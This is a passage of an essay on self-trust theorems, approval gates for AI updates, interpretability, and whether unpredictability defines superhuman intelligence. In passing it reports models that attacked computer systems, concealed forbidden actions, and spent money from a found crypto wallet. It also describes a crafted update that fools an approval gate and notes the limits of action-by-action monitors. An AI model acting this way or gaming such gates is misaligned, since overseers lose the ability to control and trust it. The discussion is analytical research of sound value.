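Demski and colleagues try to supply that missing part. They say one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

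One of their theorems is about an agent that works out its response to every possible situation in a single huge calculation. Under a fairness assumption, that only its behaviour affects its score, it gains nothing by modifying itself. But it already knows everything it will do, so the theorem breaks the rule that future actions may appear only inside quantifiers. In another theorem, the agent decides what to do in one situation at a time. It compares forcing its later self to take some action a with leaving its later self free to choose. Simplified, the theorem requires that for every a,

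$$E[u \mid \text{later self does } a]\ \le\ E[u \mid \text{later self does what it judges best}]$$

where E[u] is the score the agent expects. Suppose the best action it can name for its later self would score 7. If it expects to score at least 7 by leaving its later self free, it has no reason to interfere. If it fears mistakes and expects only 6, it will prefer to force the action.

This is a strong assumption, because the agent must not underestimate a choice it can't yet identify. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also allow a self-modification to change only one later choice. They describe their results as "mathematical sketches" and think such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

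A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge its later choices. If it underestimates them by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then modifying itself can't look better by more than ε. Under further assumptions, an agent that learns from repeated choices can reduce its average error to zero. But an agent with a low average error can still make serious mistakes. If it went badly wrong on decisions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make only 20 mistakes in its first million decisions, but it would never stop making them, and one might be enough to kill the plants. The follow-up can also drop its assumptions about how different choices affect each other, but the agent then has to explore its environment, which is dangerous if some actions can't be undone.

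Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, studied a different way of approving successors, an automated gate that examines each proposed update and always finishes with a yes or no. They proved that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, someone could write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. Random choices don't help. If a gate that flips coins were wrong at most a third of the time on every update, an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin flips and give the majority answer, which would always be right. The first proof rules out such a perfect gate.

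Moser and colleagues concede that the result for gates nearly restates Rice's theorem, although they extend it to programs that search for an improvement. Neither result makes safe approval impossible. A gate that rejects everything never approves a bad update, and a more useful gate could approve only the updates it can verify, though it would miss some good ones. Deep Blue's programmers did something similar when they chose a design they could understand.

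Engineers can also limit the number of updates and test each for a fixed time. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then reliably find any improvements in the tested score. But they also construct a series of updates in which the tested score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, if the greenhouse owner tests each new controller for a week, every version might keep the plants a little warmer that week but wear out the boiler a little sooner.

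*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related choice. If an outside judge selects the changes to a system, the system doesn't have to foresee their effects, but it still depends on that judge. To become fully autonomous, it would have to judge the changes itself, and would again face the problem of foreseeing their effects.

### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

Deep Blue's programmers could read the rule it used to choose its moves because they had written it. The developers of a large neural network write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well. They know what they rewarded, but the network may have learned a different rule that scored just as well in training. If A₁ were such a network, A₀'s argument would fail at its first step, before it reached Löb's theorem, because nobody could tell from A₁'s code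 under what conditions it acts.

KataGo is an intermediate case, since people wrote its search procedure but its neural network learned to evaluate positions. Its developers knew it would look for moves its network rated highly, but not that the network would rate a doomed ring of stones as safe.

Interpretability researchers study a trained network's numbers to work out how it reaches its outputs. A complete account would put developers in roughly the position of Deep Blue's programmers, but two leading teams have moved away from that goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly addresses problems with advanced AI. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had mainly aimed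 to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Doing this fully has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that should improve safety within about 18 months.

Difficulty was only one of the reasons for the change of priorities. Lindsey also cites urgent needs, including investigations of models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write down, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The change is therefore evidence that a full account is a long way off, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

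Anthropic's researchers have had more success in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The company already uses such tools to monitor its models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor can stop a harmful action that nobody predicted, as long as it detects the harm in time. But it checks actions one at a time, and a thousand harmless actions don't prove that the next one will be safe.

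## Does unpredictability define superhuman intelligence?

Inspectors can't list everything a superhuman agent will do, and some writers use this difficulty to define the superhuman. On their view, an agent is superhuman if humans can't predict what it will do. When Yudkowsky described his own concept of the singularity in a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, the first feature he named was "unknowability". Such a definition fails if some unpredictable things are not superhuman, because then unpredictability is not sufficient, or if some superhuman things are predictable, because then it is not necessary.

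### Coins and pinballs

Unpredictability alone cannot define superhuman intelligence, because a coin has no intelligence, yet nobody can call fair tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. A chess player who picks moves at random is also harder to predict than Deep Blue, some of whose moves are easy to guess.

In some games, unpredictability is useful, but a coin can still supply it. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Ben shows heads with probability q. Anna wins with probability q if she shows heads and 1 − q if she shows tails, so the best she can achieve is

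$$\max(q,\ 1-q)$$

This is lowest when q is one half, and Ben can make it one half by tossing his coin instead of choosing a side. Even if Anna were a superintelligence, she could then expect to win only 500 games in 1,000. She would do better only if Ben relied on his own sense of randomness and showed heads, say, 60 percent of the time. The coin makes Ben as unpredictable as anyone can be in this game, but it doesn't make him good at it, because he can expect to win only 500 games however weak his opponent is.

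Chaotic systems are unpredictable for a different reason, since their rules may involve no chance at all. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing among three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. Suppose the ball's path is uncertain by a small distance u. Because the disk is curved, the angle of its surface at the point of impact is uncertain by at least u/R. The direction in which the ball leaves is uncertain by twice that, and by the time the ball has crossed the gap, the possible paths have spread to at least

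$$u_{\text{next}} \ \ge\ \frac{2L}{R}\,u = 5u$$

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball beyond 12 bounces. The exact number depends on the debatable assumption that an atom's width is the finest possible measurement, but an instrument a thousand times more precise would add only about four bounces.

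AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses games to illustrate three kinds of task. Humans already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, they play chess far from perfectly, and no mind could plan a pinball's path through many bounces. Only tasks like chess leave much room for a superhuman planner to do better. It also argues that human brains are partly chaotic, and that even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original's detailed activity within about a second. If so, any superintelligence would find people unpredictable in some respects, just as they would find it unpredictable, so a definition based on unpredictability would make each superior to the other.

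### A bug that looked like depth

People can also mistake an error for brilliance. Kasparov was winning near the end of the first game of the 1997 match. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, says in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that the machine was considering a move that would have prolonged the game, but switched at the last second to a much worse one. Its team soon resigned. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move, but a bug had made the program choose it at random.

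In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the computer-chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first dismissed this story as nonsense. He accepted that the bug was real after another reader quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, the book by the machine's designer Feng-hsiung Hsu. According to Hsu, the bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn needlessly in a training game. It involved how the program handled its time limits, and a colleague fixed it on the night after the first game.

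Whether the bug helped Deep Blue win the match is less certain. The statistician Nate Silver, whom Boyd quotes, argued that Kasparov took the odd move as "a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell similarly suggests that Kasparov may have resigned a position he could have drawn in the second game because he assumed so strong a machine would never have allowed a draw. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov found the idea ridiculous and said the random move had no effect on his play. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* calls it speculation that the bug decided the match.

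The second game also contained a surprising move that was good. Kasparov expected the machine to go after a pawn with its queen, but it made a quiet bishop move, and he suspected that a human had helped it. Hyatt found an ordinary explanation in Deep Blue's log. Deep Blue had scored the queen move higher until it searched one level deeper, where that move's score fell below the bishop move's. Greengard described Kasparov's confusion at an opponent that could "play like God, then play like an idiot". Both kinds of move surprised Kasparov, so he couldn't use his surprise to distinguish the good moves from the bad ones.

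AI agents surprise their makers without showing any sign of genius. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 disclosed cases of misbehaviour, including one in which a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found in public.

### Superhuman but predictable

A superhuman intelligence doesn't have to be unpredictable either, at least not in every action. Mathematicians have solved the game Connect Four, and the first player can force a win only by starting in the centre column. Anyone who knows this can predict the opening move of a program that plays perfectly. Similarly, an AI that was better at medicine than every human doctor would still tell someone with a badly bleeding arm to press on the wound.

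A defender of the definition can reply that a superhuman agent need only be unpredictable somewhere. That answers these two examples, but it doesn't cover an agent that reveals what it is going to do. Suppose a chess engine prints each of its moves a minute before playing it. This gives its opponent little advantage, because the opponent would see the move soon anyway. (In matching pennies, the same habit would lose every game.) Spectators can now predict all the engine's moves, and it still beats every human, so its play is superhuman without being unpredictable.

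The defender might answer that the spectators are using the engine's own work. This is fair, and the definition could require people to predict the agent without its help. But some agents might be easy to predict without announcing anything. A superhuman driver would probably keep to its lane and brake early, because other drivers are safer when they know what a car will do. Its advantage might be reacting within milliseconds to a child running into the road. A passenger could predict that it would brake, but could not brake as fast.

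Skilled people also avoid situations that are hard to predict. The professional pinball players Heninger describes catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They mostly keep it out of the chaotic parts of the table, which Heninger says makes for "a pretty boring game".

### Adding success to the definition

A definition of superhuman intelligence based on unpredictability must also require the agent to succeed beyond what the best humans can achieve. Requiring only that it reliably succeed would rule out the coin, the pinball and the random chess move. It would still include a child who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly and rolls a die to choose the first square, because nobody can predict the child's opening and the child never loses.

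The definition must also say which tasks count, as an example from Vinge suggests. In his reply to Hanson's contributors, Vinge asked whether anyone would want "animal unpredictability" in a system that people's lives depended on. He thought they would if the system was extremely large and complex, and pointed out that people had already trusted their lives to animals, citing the fictional collie Lassie. A real rescue dog may find a skier under the snow better than any human could, and by a route its handler could not have predicted, but it does so because of its better sense of smell rather than greater intelligence.

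Suppose the definition now requires a superhuman agent to outperform the best humans at intellectual tasks and to make moves they can't predict. If the humans have the same information and limits as the agent, the second condition adds nothing, because the copying argument already shows that they can't predict everything the agent does. When the argument doesn't apply, as with the engine that prints its moves, the second condition can exclude an agent that is clearly superhuman. The definition therefore needs only the first condition.

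Several existing definitions rely on performance alone, including Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine, which Vinge quoted in 1993, and the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Vinge once suggested testing a whole world by whether its people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He accepted, based on Nielsen's examples, that some clear goals would remain out of reach.

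Performance is a usable test only if people can recognize success. Vinge also allowed that humans might not realize that a superhuman creation was intelligent and might take it for "just another force of nature". If they didn't know what it was trying to do, they couldn't judge its performance. Its unpredictability wouldn't help them recognize its intelligence either, since storms are also unpredictable.

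### Whose horizon?

Chislenko, one of the 1998 commentators, wanted to replace "singularity" with "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer. Different people reach it at different points, and its position keeps changing.

Tools can move a player's horizon a long way, even when the engine he is predicting is no weaker than before. In the Lichess tests, a weakened Stockfish agreed with the stronger version far more often than human players did, so a player who consults the weakened version can predict many more of the stronger version's moves.

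Definitions based on performance have a similar problem, because a person with a good engine can compete with another engine. In a contest, though, the organizers can ban phones and set a time limit. A defender of the unpredictability definition could set similar limits by specifying that the predictor is the best human expert, working alone, with as much time as the machine. That would give the definition a fixed meaning, but it would no longer describe the horizon most people face.

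Chislenko thought the singularity in this sense had already arrived for most people, since they had no useful model of how civilization was developing. He expected research groups to build more accurate models than any individual could, and thought a group of specialists might still be able to predict some of what was coming even when nobody else could.

A horizon doesn't require superhuman minds. *Re: The Singularity*, from the same debate, points out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and that people in 1898 did no better with 1998. It argues that Vinge was worried not just about wrong forecasts but that people might be unable even to imagine the possibilities. It mentions that Benjamin Franklin thought of cryonics, preserving people to revive them later, in the 18th century. Whether people can imagine a possibility is a more demanding test than whether they can predict it, and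 it resembles cognitive uncontainability. But the result still depends on who is doing the imagining, since most of Franklin's neighbours would not have thought of cryonics.

### What a forecaster would have to record

Unpredictability can be measured if someone keeps careful records. Before each action, a forecaster would have to write down:

- the actions she can think of, with a probability for each and one for "something else"
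- the information, tools and time she has
- the result she expects

Afterwards she would record what the agent did and calculate her average surprisal. If the agent would choose with the same probabilities each time the situation came up, this average has two parts:

$$\text{average surprisal} = H + D$$

H is the entropy of the agent's choices, the average surprise that would remain even for a forecaster who knew the agent perfectly. D is the extra surprise that comes from the forecaster's mistaken probabilities. For a fair coin, H is 1 bit, and D is zero if the forecaster gives heads and tails equal chances. Suppose instead that an engine picks at random between two equally good moves, and the forecaster gives one of them a probability of 1/4 and the other 1/8. Her surprisal is 2 bits or 3 bits, an average of 2.5. The engine's randomness accounts for 1 bit of that (H), and her mistaken probabilities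 account for the other 1.5 (D).

A test for superhuman intelligence would have to use D, because H only measures noise. To separate the two, researchers could start many copies of a program in exactly the same situation and count how often the copies take each action, but they couldn't do that with a person, let alone a civilization.

A high D doesn't indicate intelligence either. Suppose a program always plays the worst legal move. A forecaster who expects sensible play might give that move a 1-in-1,000 chance, so her surprisal would be about 10 bits, all due to her own mistake. She would need the result of the game to learn that the program was bad. Her records would therefore have to include how well the agent did, which performance-based definitions already measure.

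Outside games, the numbers also depend on how finely she describes the actions. If she is 90 percent sure that an AI will accept an invitation by email, and it does, her surprisal is only 0.15 bits. She has almost no chance of predicting every word of its reply, but the same is true of a child's reply. She can compare two agents only if she describes their actions at the same level of detail.

In his 1998 comment, Nielsen used a looser test, under which something is predictable to the extent that people don't consider all possible futures equally likely. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, for example, but forecasters had good reason to favour Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. By that standard, very little is completely unpredictable, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

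### The "mental block"

Several participants in the 1998 discussion thought the definition was harmful as well as inaccurate. Bostrom said that making unpredictability part of the meaning of "singularity" tended to create a "mental block" and removed the reason to steer events. He pointed out that the claim is very strong, because it means that nobody could ever know much about the world after the singularity, not just that nobody does now.

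Hanson said that the word "unknowable" had stopped many smart people from thinking seriously past a certain point, and that Vinge's fans regularly scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to scold the fans instead. Sandberg had made a similar complaint about discussions of the Transcension, the version of the singularity in which people become something unknowable. Broderick quoted him as saying that people end these discussions by declaring that nobody can predict anything about such a world, much as religious believers say "It is the Will of God". Sandberg thought this also made people feel helpless, because the change came to seem like destiny.

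Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they would be unknowable. He wrote that it was fun and that, if the change came slowly, it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so". His answer gave his fans little support. Speculation can save lives only if some of it is right, so Vinge had effectively conceded Bostrom's practical point.

Later in the debate, Vinge softened his claim by adding that his two basic claims left completely open what the later world would be like. Bostrom and Hanson had asked for a concept that didn't discourage thought, but Hanson had also hoped to examine a precise thesis, and he was frustrated to find too little left to argue about. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

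Transpolitica's later essay *What is the Singularity?* keeps "inherent unpredictability" in its definition and argues that this is compatible with acting urgently. People can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas that nobody can yet conceive of, which is a reason to expect profound changes. This answers the charge that the definition makes people passive. It is less helpful against Bostrom's objection, since someone can know that a change will be profound without knowing which actions would improve it.

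### The case for keeping it

The best reason to keep mentioning unpredictability is that performance-based definitions leave out one of the most important consequences of superhuman ability. An inspector who knew only Good's definition would expect the machine to do better than people, but he might not realize until he tried that he couldn't approve it by listing its actions.

Doctors treat some symptoms in a similar way. They diagnose diabetes by measuring blood sugar rather than by asking about thirst, because hot weather also makes people thirsty and some diabetics feel no unusual thirst. They still tell people about thirst because it is often the first symptom patients notice.

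Vinge sometimes treated unpredictability as a symptom of the approaching singularity. In 1998 he suggested watching how engineers built their largest systems. He would bet that progress would stall if they kept writing deterministic software. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. Developers now train their leading AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so this symptom has appeared. But a system can be unpredictable without being superhuman, just as a dog can be hard to predict without being smarter than its owner.
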